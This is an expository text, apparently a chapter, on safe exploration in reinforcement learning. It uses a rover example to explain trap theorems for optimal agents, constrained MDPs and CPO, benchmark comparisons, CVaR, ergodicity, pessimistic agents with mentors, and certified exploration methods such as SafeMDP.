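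The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated", a word that implies this outcome is bad too. They grant that it would not suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. They use it because they think a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing most others. But a rover that ends up on a fenced plain with no hazards also satisfies the theorem, and few people would call that a bad outcome. The theorem establishes only that destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible. The further claim that both outcomes are bad is plausible for an agent with wide powers and less so for one with a narrow job.

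Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard than low regret measured from the start, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. Even so, it requires a surprising amount of exploration.

### How the known optimal agents explore

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet one of these standards. All three start with a probability for every environment in the class and update it by Bayes' rule, but they explore differently.

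*Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were the real one for as long as the agent's discounting gives future rewards significant weight. Then it draws again. While the rover stays on top of the cliff, its observations fit the world in which driving off leads to Heaven just as well as they fit the true one, so that world's probability does not shrink to zero. Sooner or later the agent draws that world and drives off. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero, but left open whether it is weakly optimal in Lattimore and Hutter's sense. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal and add that all three agents satisfy the Try Everything lemma even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

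Leike and colleagues also show how wasteful this kind of exploration can be. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever among the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the first lever and gets 1 less in total than an agent that knows the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and gets about 50 less. If the levers that give nothing were traps, its first pull would hit a trap 99 times out of 100.

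*BayesExp* explores for information. Let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent gives environment $\nu$ after history $h$. If new observations $h'$ arrive, its *information gain* is

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

which measures how far its beliefs have moved. The agent can't predict in which direction they will move, but it can calculate how far to expect them to. Whenever the expected gain is above a threshold, which falls over time, BayesExp spends a stretch of time doing whatever it expects to be most informative. Otherwise it pursues reward.

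Expected information gain differs from the value of information. For a perfect test of whether the slope is sound, the expected gain is 1 bit when the rover thinks soundness has a probability of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. It is greatest at 0.5, whereas the value of information peaked at 0.86. More importantly for safety, the expected gain does not depend on the penalty $L$ for getting stuck. At even odds, driving onto the slope and sinking yields 1 bit, the same as a photograph that settles the question. An agent that plans a long series of experiments has some reason to avoid a trap that would stop it learning, but that reason does not depend on $L$ either.

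The third agent is *Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Lattimore and Hutter had proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. A strongly optimal agent eventually has to give up long runs of exploration, and once a deterministic agent has done so, a reward could appear that only a long run would reveal. An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores more and more rarely but never stops, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ grows without limit. This schedule can still miss a feature of the world that is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the agent will explore, on average, at only one of those steps.

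Inq therefore ties exploration to what there is to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each chosen to maximize expected information gain, and at every step it follows a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It doesn't commit itself to finishing. For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so the chance that Inq chooses to follow it at all three steps is at most one in 46,656. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the probability of exploring goes to zero. Inq is strongly optimal provided that it does not become ever more far-sighted as it ages, and the full force of the theorem applies to it.

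### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs has no obligation to try everything. Cohen and colleagues work through a small example. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability ½ to the possibility that action 1 never pays, and probability

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

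to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ Its discount factor is 0.9, and it scales returns so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1.

Never exploring is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries action 1 once, at step 0, and keeps to it if it pays. The chance that it pays at once is ¼. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and then collects ½ for ever, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The trial is therefore worth

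$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

and the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial, however long the agent waits before making it, is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent will never touch action 1 again. It doesn't even take a failure as late as step 100. A single trial is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, and after a failure at step $f$ that chance can never exceed $1/(f+3)$. Any failure from step 8 onwards ends exploration for good.

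When the agent stops exploring, it gives up any guarantee of doing well in the worlds it has dismissed as unlikely. If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent will keep collecting ½ and never observe anything that corrects its mistake. Its shortfall is ½ at every step, so it is not even weakly optimal. However, it had estimated the chance of being in such a world at less than 1 percent. In this example, a failed trial loses only a single reward. If failure meant getting 0 forever, a trial would be worthwhile only with a better than even chance of success, and under these beliefs the agent would never explore.

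Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, may also stop exploring for this reason. A commenter on Cohen's forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why the lesson wasn't simply to prefer AIXI's kind of optimality. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, so it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance between learning and staying safe. This is one reason to have someone else guide the agent's exploration.

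The choice of prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on worlds that behave normally while the agent follows the policy but give zero reward forever once it deviates. If these worlds get 99 percent of the weight, the expected value of deviating is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, however much better the alternatives really are. Following the policy produces no evidence against the prior, because the normal worlds and the punishing ones look identical until the agent deviates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under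 some prior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy for AIXI's failure to become asymptotically optimal. Exploration frees the agent from a bad prior, but it also makes the agent test the traps.

### Finite lives and prior knowledge

The theorem is about infinite time and doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, so destruction with probability 1 may come too late to matter. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each exploration has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. In a million steps it will explore about 14 times and has an 87 percent chance of surviving. After a trillion steps, its chance of having survived is still 75 percent.

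Asymptotic optimality also guarantees nothing about a finite lifetime. A rover could stay on firm ground for its whole mission, start exploring a century later, and still satisfy the definition. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about how an agent behaves before the limit. They also prove that no deterministic program is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because for any such program there is a computable environment that simulates it and rewards every action except the one it will take.

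The difficulty remains when the agent's life is finite, because regret in Heaven or Hell is proportional to $T$ however short $T$ is. Exploration rules built for the infinite case can also fail quickly. Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. All three agents explored until they fell into a trap, even though their initial beliefs included traps as one of four things a square might contain.

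Prior knowledge matters more, because the proof of the lemma depends on worlds such as the one where the eighth drive off the cliff brings endless reward. A guarantee over all computable environments has to cover that world, however improbable it is. If the designers exclude such worlds, the agent no longer has to test for them. Another commenter on the forum post made this point about worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know these laws won't change, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

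Shrinking the class of possible environments does not by itself protect an agent from traps. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) showed that with finitely many possible environments, an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally at every step. But Heaven or Hell has only two environments, and an optimistic agent there picks an action and counts as optimal afterwards, even if it ends up in hell. The agent's prior knowledge has to rule out the particular uncertainty that makes a trap dangerous. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) shows that if some single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment of a class, the Bayesian agent for that class does too. Ergodic Markov decision processes meet this condition, but the Heaven or Hell pair does not.

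This kind of knowledge protects an agent only if it is correct. A rover whose models left out soft soil under a firm crust would have no reason to test the crust and could drive onto it without exploring.

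## Writing caution into the objective

In the earlier calculations, only the penalty $L$ discouraged the rover from getting stuck. The designer had to choose $L$, and choosing it well is hard because it sets every trade-off between damage and progress. A designer may find it easier to state how much damage is acceptable and let the learning algorithm work out the trade-off.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) makes this possible by adding a second signal. Each step produces a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a wheel slips badly and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget $d$, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

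$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. The agent's objective is still fixed: it now judges plans by the reward and the budget together, and has no reason to question either.

### Putting a price on damage

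The commonest way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget into a price. The agent maximizes $r - \lambda c$, where the price $\lambda$ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of experience, the algorithm raises the price if the agent went over budget and lowers it if the agent stayed under:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the rover travels back and forth between two sites. The direct route earns 10 and causes 4 units of wheel wear, while a detour earns 6 and causes 1. The wear budget is 2 units per trip, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the penalty per unit of wear starts at zero.

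| Trip | Price $\lambda$ | Direct route, less wear | Detour, less wear | Choice | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Direct | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Direct | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Detour | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Detour | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Direct | 2 |

From the second trip on, the rover repeats a cycle of one direct trip and two detours. Its average wear is exactly 2 and its average reward is 7.33, the best any policy can do within this budget. A single policy can match this only by randomly choosing the direct route a third of the time. Eitan Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs established that the best policy may have to be random, as Kushwaha and colleagues note.

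The two routes are equally attractive when the penalty is 4/3 per unit of wear. This is also how much the rover's reward per trip would rise if one more unit of wear were permitted. No fixed penalty would reliably produce the right mixture of routes, because the rover would always cross the rocks if the penalty were below 4/3 and always take the long way round if it were above.

But the rover still exceeds the budget on every third trip. This does not matter if the budget limits gradual wear, because only the total counts. If 4 units meant a broken wheel, keeping the average within budget would not prevent the break.

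### Limiting each update

A Lagrangian method raises the price only after the agent has overspent. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, usually known as CPO, that tries to keep every new policy within the budget. It first collects experience with the current policy $\pi_k$, then uses this experience to estimate the cost of a slightly different policy $\pi$:

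$$J_c(\pi) \approx J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\,A_c(s,a)\right]$$

The average is over the states the current policy visits and the actions it takes there. $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost of action $a$ in state $s$ compared with the current policy's average from that state. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the current one. CPO estimates the reward in the same way.

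These estimates are reliable only for policies close to the current one. CPO therefore considers only policies within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action choices differ from the current policy's by at most a limit $\delta$. It picks the policy in this region that has the highest estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the budget. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward.

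*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a bound on how far one update can overshoot the budget. It also derives a stricter update that guarantees the constraint, but its steps would be too small to be practical, so CPO only approximates it. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list CPO and the standard Lagrangian algorithms as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

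The recovery step can also make an agent permanently timid. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a two-decision problem, retold here with a rover. The rover can reach the outcrop only by crossing a ledge, where one turn is safe and the other may send it over the edge. The cost budget is zero. At first the rover turns at random, so it could reduce its expected cost either by learning which turn to take or by staying away from the ledge. CPO's updates never make it more likely to go to the ledge, because more visits would raise the expected cost while it still sometimes takes the wrong turn. If it starts by going there half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

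### A comparison of trained agents

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven safe learning algorithms with PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores costs. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as pushing a block past hazards or walking under a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. Training lasted 500 million steps. They counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. CPO was not among the algorithms, but FOCOPS, which also uses a trust region, was. Five of the eight results were:

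| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Share of the 24 settings where it was safe | Settings where it had the highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update with a trust region | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent is over budget | 71% | 8 |

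The percentages don't show how large the violations were. All seven of P3O's failures had average costs between 25.2 and 29, while PPO's average cost reached 1,245 on one running task. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure had an average cost of 25.3.

PPO-Lagrangian often stayed safe by achieving little. At the hardest level of the pushing task it earned a reward of 5.8, while FOCOPS earned 40.8, also within the budget. Some of this gap may come from tuning. On the easiest level of the same task, a tighter limit on the size of each update raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, well above that of FOCOPS, and its cost stayed just within the budget. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that constraints work than evidence that any one way of enforcing them is best. A fixed penalty met the budget half as often as an adjustable one.

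### Safe at the end, safe while learning, and never unsafe

The CRAX table covers only the weakest guarantee, a safe final policy. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the algorithms exceeded the budget during training at the easiest level. On a task that required a humanoid robot to run below a speed limit, all four finished within the budget, but three had gone over it while learning. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within it but barely learned to run. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself.

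A stronger guarantee limits violations during training, either in number or in total cost. This suits a machine that learns in the real world and suffers only repairable damage. On the pushing and circling tasks, all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the cost limit during training, because the agent had to learn which behaviours were unsafe before it could avoid them.

The strongest guarantee is that the agent never violates the constraint, even while learning. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, which can cause irreversible damage if exceeded even once. A CMDP can express this requirement with a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. But an algorithm that learns about costs by incurring them cannot meet this budget from the start.

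Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms and their own with a budget of zero. On a difficult navigation task, CPO completed 86 percent of episodes without a violation, but its average reward was −1.5. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 2.8 but completed only 47 percent of episodes without a violation. Their own algorithm, which requires each update to achieve only part of the largest available cost reduction, completed 68 percent without a violation and averaged 2.4. These figures come from the end of training, which they assume takes place in simulation or under controlled conditions. They leave safe exploration out of their scope.

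The Heaven or Hell problem shows why an agent can't get the strongest guarantee without prior knowledge. The agent must start with at least one course of action that it knows to be safe. To do anything else, it must also have a way to judge whether an action is safe before trying it, for example from a known limit on how sharply the ground can change between neighbouring squares. Methods that certify a set of safe states rely on such knowledge. Shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions, typically need an accurate model of how the world responds.

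Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, criticize planners that allow for small errors in the transition probabilities but assume the probabilities are roughly known everywhere. To learn them that well, an agent would have to observe every failure state the planner is supposed to avoid.

### When the average is within budget

A policy can meet its budget and still be unacceptable. Suppose the budget is 25 per trip and the rover has two routes. The rocky route causes 24 units of wear every time. The smooth route causes none on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the remaining trip the rover falls into a pit and is lost, which counts as a cost of 20,000. The smooth route's average cost is 20, so it satisfies a limit on expected cost and even counts as safer than the rocky route.

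Testing may not reveal the problem. If an evaluation runs 128 episodes, as in CRAX, there is an 88 percent chance that the pit never appears and the measured cost is zero.

One remedy is to limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A limit of one in 10,000 would exclude the smooth route. Wachi and colleagues note that problems with such constraints are hard to solve directly, so algorithms often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. For the same limit, this is at least as strict, since the chance of any unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them. It can be much stricter, because a rover that spends 100 steps in a pit has had one accident but taken 100 unsafe steps.

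*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, looks at how bad the bad outcomes are. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a payoff $Z$, where low values are bad, it can be written as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \max_{z}\left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z - Z,\,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

and the best $z$ is the cutoff between the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. The worst 1 percent of trips on the smooth route have an average cost of 2,000, compared with 24 on the rocky route, so a CVaR budget of 25 permits only the rocky route. *TRC* (2023) combines a constraint of this kind with a trust region like CPO's.

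*Worst-case optimization* goes further and chooses the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The original hollow example shows how much these criteria can differ. As before, reaching the outcrop is worth 1, getting stuck $-4$ and staying put 0.3, while a perfect inspection subtracts 0.05. Let the slope be sound with probability 0.995.

| Strategy | Expected value | Average of the worst 5% | Worst outcome |
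|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | **0.975** | 0.50 | −4 |
| Inspect first | 0.947 | **0.88** | 0.25 |
| Stay put | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Each criterion favours a different strategy. An agent that maximizes expected value drives, one that maximizes CVaR at 5 percent inspects, and one that considers only the worst outcome stays where it is, because even inspecting would lose it 0.05 if the slope were found unsafe.

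CVaR covers the range between the other two criteria. In this gamble, driving is best if $\alpha$ is above about 43 percent, inspecting if it is between 0.54 and 43 percent, and staying if it is below 0.54 percent. A designer who picks $\alpha$ is therefore choosing between strategies, much as one who picks $L$ does.

CVaR also depends on the probabilities being right. If the rover is wrongly certain that the slope is sound, every criterion in the table favors driving. Pure worst-case optimization does not use probabilities, but it requires a choice of which outcomes count as possible, and if every conceivable outcome counts, hardly any action is acceptable. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

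A milder version plans for the worst-case model rather than the worst-case outcome. If the designers know only that the slope is sound with a probability between 0.9 and 0.999, the rover can evaluate each plan at 0.9, the least favourable value, and inspecting is then the best plan.

### Many agents or one long life

An expected value averages over many hypothetical runs of a policy, but a rover gets only one run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average reward across many agents at one moment equals one agent's average reward over a very long time. When the two differ, a policy can have a high average reward across agents and still turn out badly for almost every agent that follows it.

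The first example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed, so its average reward over unlimited time falls to zero.

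However, the robot in this example doesn't have to give up expected value to be cautious. The mistake is to compare single trips. If the robot adds up its expected rewards over its whole working life and counts destruction as the end of them, the safe route has the higher total when that life lasts at least 23 trips. A robot that discounts the future will still go direct if each trip counts for less than about 92 percent as much as the one before.

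The second example is different, because adding up the future does not help. An agent repeatedly bets all its wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The expected factor per round is

$$\tfrac12 \times 1.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 1.05$$

so expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But over a long run about half the tosses are heads and half are tails. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, in either order, so the typical factor per round is

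$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$$

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original wealth. Their average is about 1.10, but three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, an agent that began with 100 has an expected wealth of about 13,000, because a few agents make enormous gains, but the median wealth is about 0.52 and only about 14 percent of agents are ahead.

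If the agent bets only half its wealth each round, its typical wealth stays the same, since $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. Typical growth is highest when it bets a quarter, at about 0.6 percent per round. An agent that maximizes expected wealth would reject betting a quarter, because that lowers expected growth from 5 percent per round to 1.25 percent.

The right criterion depends on the purpose. A large group of agents that pooled their winnings after each round could come close to 5 percent growth, so expected value would suit their owner. A single agent that has to bet from its own past winnings has more reason to care about typical growth. The coin game has no trap, since the agent's wealth never reaches zero, but each loss reduces what it can bet next. A rover faces something similar if every bit of damage slows its later work.

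Ordinary reinforcement learning does not solve this problem on its own. Baumann and colleagues describe earlier work in which a PPO agent learned a less reckless strategy for the coin game than betting everything, but its wealth still shrank. Maximizing average reward per step doesn't help either, because that objective also takes an expectation first. Baumann and colleagues review three remedies: transforming the returns before learning from them, adding typical growth to the objective, and training the agent on repeated rounds so that it experiences compounding. All three have improved results in the coin game, but researchers have applied them only to fairly simple environments.

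### An agent that assumes the worst of its plausible worlds

The criteria so far need a list of costs or outcomes, and designers may not be able to list every danger. Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent for this situation. Like Thompson sampling and Inq, it keeps an updated probability for each of many possible worlds, or world-models. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy

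$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has kept and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$ after history $h$. The agent still uses probabilities within each model. It is pessimistic only about which model is true. Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent should act on a pattern once it is more than 99 percent confident that the pattern is real.

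Their main safety result concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning anything that has not yet happened in the agent's history. Take any event $E$ that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. Imagine a world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives this world at the start, the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

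$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The guarantee does not cover steps at which the agent hands the choice to a mentor.

The proof reverses the Try Everything argument. An asymptotically optimal agent takes risks because the outcome might be very good, whereas the pessimistic agent avoids them because it might be very bad. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true environment, so no observation can favor one over the other. With a high enough $\beta$, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the set. Any plan that would cause $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent prefers any plan with a higher worst-case value.

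The result is attractive because the designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the guarantee is weak for dangers to which the agent assigns a very low probability. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under a mentor's control could raise these probabilities considerably. The guarantee also requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

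The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. A rover's first arrival at the outcrop is as unprecedented as its first fall into a crater. If $\beta$ is high enough to rule out both, the rover is safe but will not reach its goal unless a mentor takes it there.

Still more pessimism leads to paralysis. Suppose a rover can only drive or stay, and scales its returns from 0 to 1. It gives a probability of 0.90 to an ordinary world where driving is worth 0.8 and staying 0.3. It gives 0.07 to the same world except that driving leads to zero reward forever, and 0.02 to the same world except that staying does. The last 0.01 is spread over other possibilities. With $\beta = 0.85$, the rover considers only the ordinary world and drives. With $\beta = 0.95$, it adds the world where driving is fatal, and stays. With $\beta = 0.98$, it also adds the world where staying is fatal. Both options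 now have a worst-case value of zero, so the rover has no reason to prefer either.

Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor to choose whenever this happens. They assume that true rewards are always above some positive minimum, and prove that the agent then reaches this impasse only finitely many times. A rover with no mentor would have to break the tie arbitrarily or do nothing. If it does nothing and comes to no harm, it can eventually rule out the world where staying is fatal. It would then prefer to stay, and would never learn whether the slope was safe.

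## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

A cautious rover can still learn about the slope if readings from firm ground are also evidence about the ground nearby. It can then move outward a little at a time, going only where its evidence already indicates that the ground is safe.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore as long as it could probably still get home. Suppose the rover follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until its operators recall it at some random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

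$$\Pr(\text{the rover gets home from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r) \ge \delta$$

where $S_T$ is its position at the recall. The probability takes in chance events, the time of the recall and the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

The definition requires a single return policy that works often enough across all the worlds that are possible under the rover's beliefs. This is stricter than requiring that a route home exists. For example, the rover might be in a valley with two gullies leading out, one going home and the other ending in a pit. If it can't tell them apart, it has only an even chance of getting back, even though there is certainly a route.

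Planning with average probabilities doesn't work either. Suppose a bank is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would get the rover up with a probability of 99.9 percent. In reality, its chance is 50 percent however often it tries. In the Mars simulation, a rover that required a 98 percent chance of return under the average model did as badly as one with no safety constraint.

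Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. Each condition in the puzzle lists three statements about true-or-false variables, and at least one of the three must hold. On the map, each condition becomes a row of three gates on the way home, and a gate is open only if its statement holds. The agent considers every combination of true and false values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination satisfies all the conditions. One variable can control gates in several rows, so the agent can't check the rows separately, and 30 variables have more than a billion combinations.

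Moldovan and Abbeel therefore substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. For a bank that is climbable with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt. The average model predicts $1/p$ attempts, so the agent calculates its chance of return as

$$1 - \frac{1}{p}\cdot 2p(1-p) = 2p - 1$$

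when the true chance is $p$. At $p = 0.8$ this gives 0.6, which doubles the estimated chance of failure. The agent rejects some plans that are safe enough, but it never accepts one that its own beliefs make too dangerous.

On the simulated Martian terrain, the rover learned less at stricter safety levels. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 35,975 units at a level of 70 percent, 12,660 at 90 percent and 7,680 at 98 percent, and at 100 percent it could not explore at all. Even at 98 percent, it learned more than the unconstrained rover, which reduced its uncertainty by 3,214 units. The safety level applied only to each plan, and the rover replanned after every step, treating its current position as the new home, so risk could accumulate. Ten independent risks of 2 percent, for example, would lower its chance of avoiding trouble to 82 percent.

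### Certifying one cell at a time

The SafeMDP algorithm, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduces the computation by treating the safety of a state separately from the routes to and from it. The agent knows where each move leads, but it doesn't know the safety value of each state, which must be at least some threshold $h$. It starts from a few states that its designers guarantee to be safe, and it can take noisy measurements of the safety value at the states it visits.

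The agent can judge states it has not visited because safety changes gradually. Let $k$ be the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance, and let $l(s')$ be the lowest value that the agent's readings leave plausible at a certified state $s'$. A new state $s$ passes the safety test if, for some $s'$,

$$l(s') - k\,|s - s'| \ge h$$

The agent then removes any state that it can't reach from the certified set in one move, and any from which it can't return to that set through states that pass the test. A ledge at the bottom of a drop may be firm, but the rover leaves it out unless there is a way back up.

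Next the agent chooses where to measure. If $u(s)$ is the highest plausible value at a certified state $s$, a reading there could extend the certified set only if $u(s) - k\,|s-s'| \ge h$ for some uncertified $s'$. Of the states that meet this condition, the agent picks the one it is most uncertain about, takes the shortest safe path there, takes a reading and starts again. It stops when none of these states is uncertain enough to be worth measuring.

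For example, a rover starts at cell 0 in a corridor of numbered cells, and its goal is at cell 7. The safety threshold is 0, safety changes by at most 0.4 from one cell to the next, and readings are exact.

| Reading | Lowest possible safety further along | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at cell 0 | 0.6 at cell 1, 0.2 at cell 2, −0.2 at cell 3 | Cells 1 and 2 |
| 0.9 at cell 2 | 0.5 at cell 3, 0.1 at cell 4, −0.3 at cell 5 | Cells 3 and 4 |
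| 0.1 at cell 4 | −0.3 at cell 5 | None |

Measuring the cells the agent skipped won't help. Cell 3 must be exactly 0.5 to fit the readings on either side of it, and cell 1 can be at most 1.3. Neither measurement would rule out −0.3 at cell 5.

The ground from cell 5 to the goal may be entirely safe, with values of, say, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. But the rover would have made the same observations if cell 5 were at −0.3, so no method that must rule out unsafe cells can go further on this evidence. A camera that could read cell 5 from cell 4, or a mentor who already knew the ground, might get the rover past this point.

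SafeMDP also ignores how much the goal is worth. Suppose the rover assigns equal probability to every value from −0.3 to 0.5 at cell 5, so the cell is safe with probability 0.625. Suppose also that everything beyond cell 5 is safe. With the payoffs used earlier, where getting stuck is worth −4 and staying put 0.3, an agent that maximizes expected value would also stop, because it would need the cell to be safe with probability at least 0.86. If getting stuck were worth only −0.3, it would need a probability of just 0.46 and would go on. The SafeMDP rover would stay at cell 4 in both cases.

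Noise shrinks the set further. If each reading could be off by 0.2, the reading of 0.9 at cell 2 would guarantee only 0.7 there and −0.1 at cell 4. The rover would have to repeat its measurements until the margin of error fell to 0.1 before it could certify cell 4.

For real terrain, SafeMDP gets its upper and lower limits from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby readings to predict values at unvisited places, with a margin of error. SafeMDP's main theorem guarantees with high probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state and that, after a finite number of measurements, it has certified everything it could safely certify with readings of a chosen accuracy.

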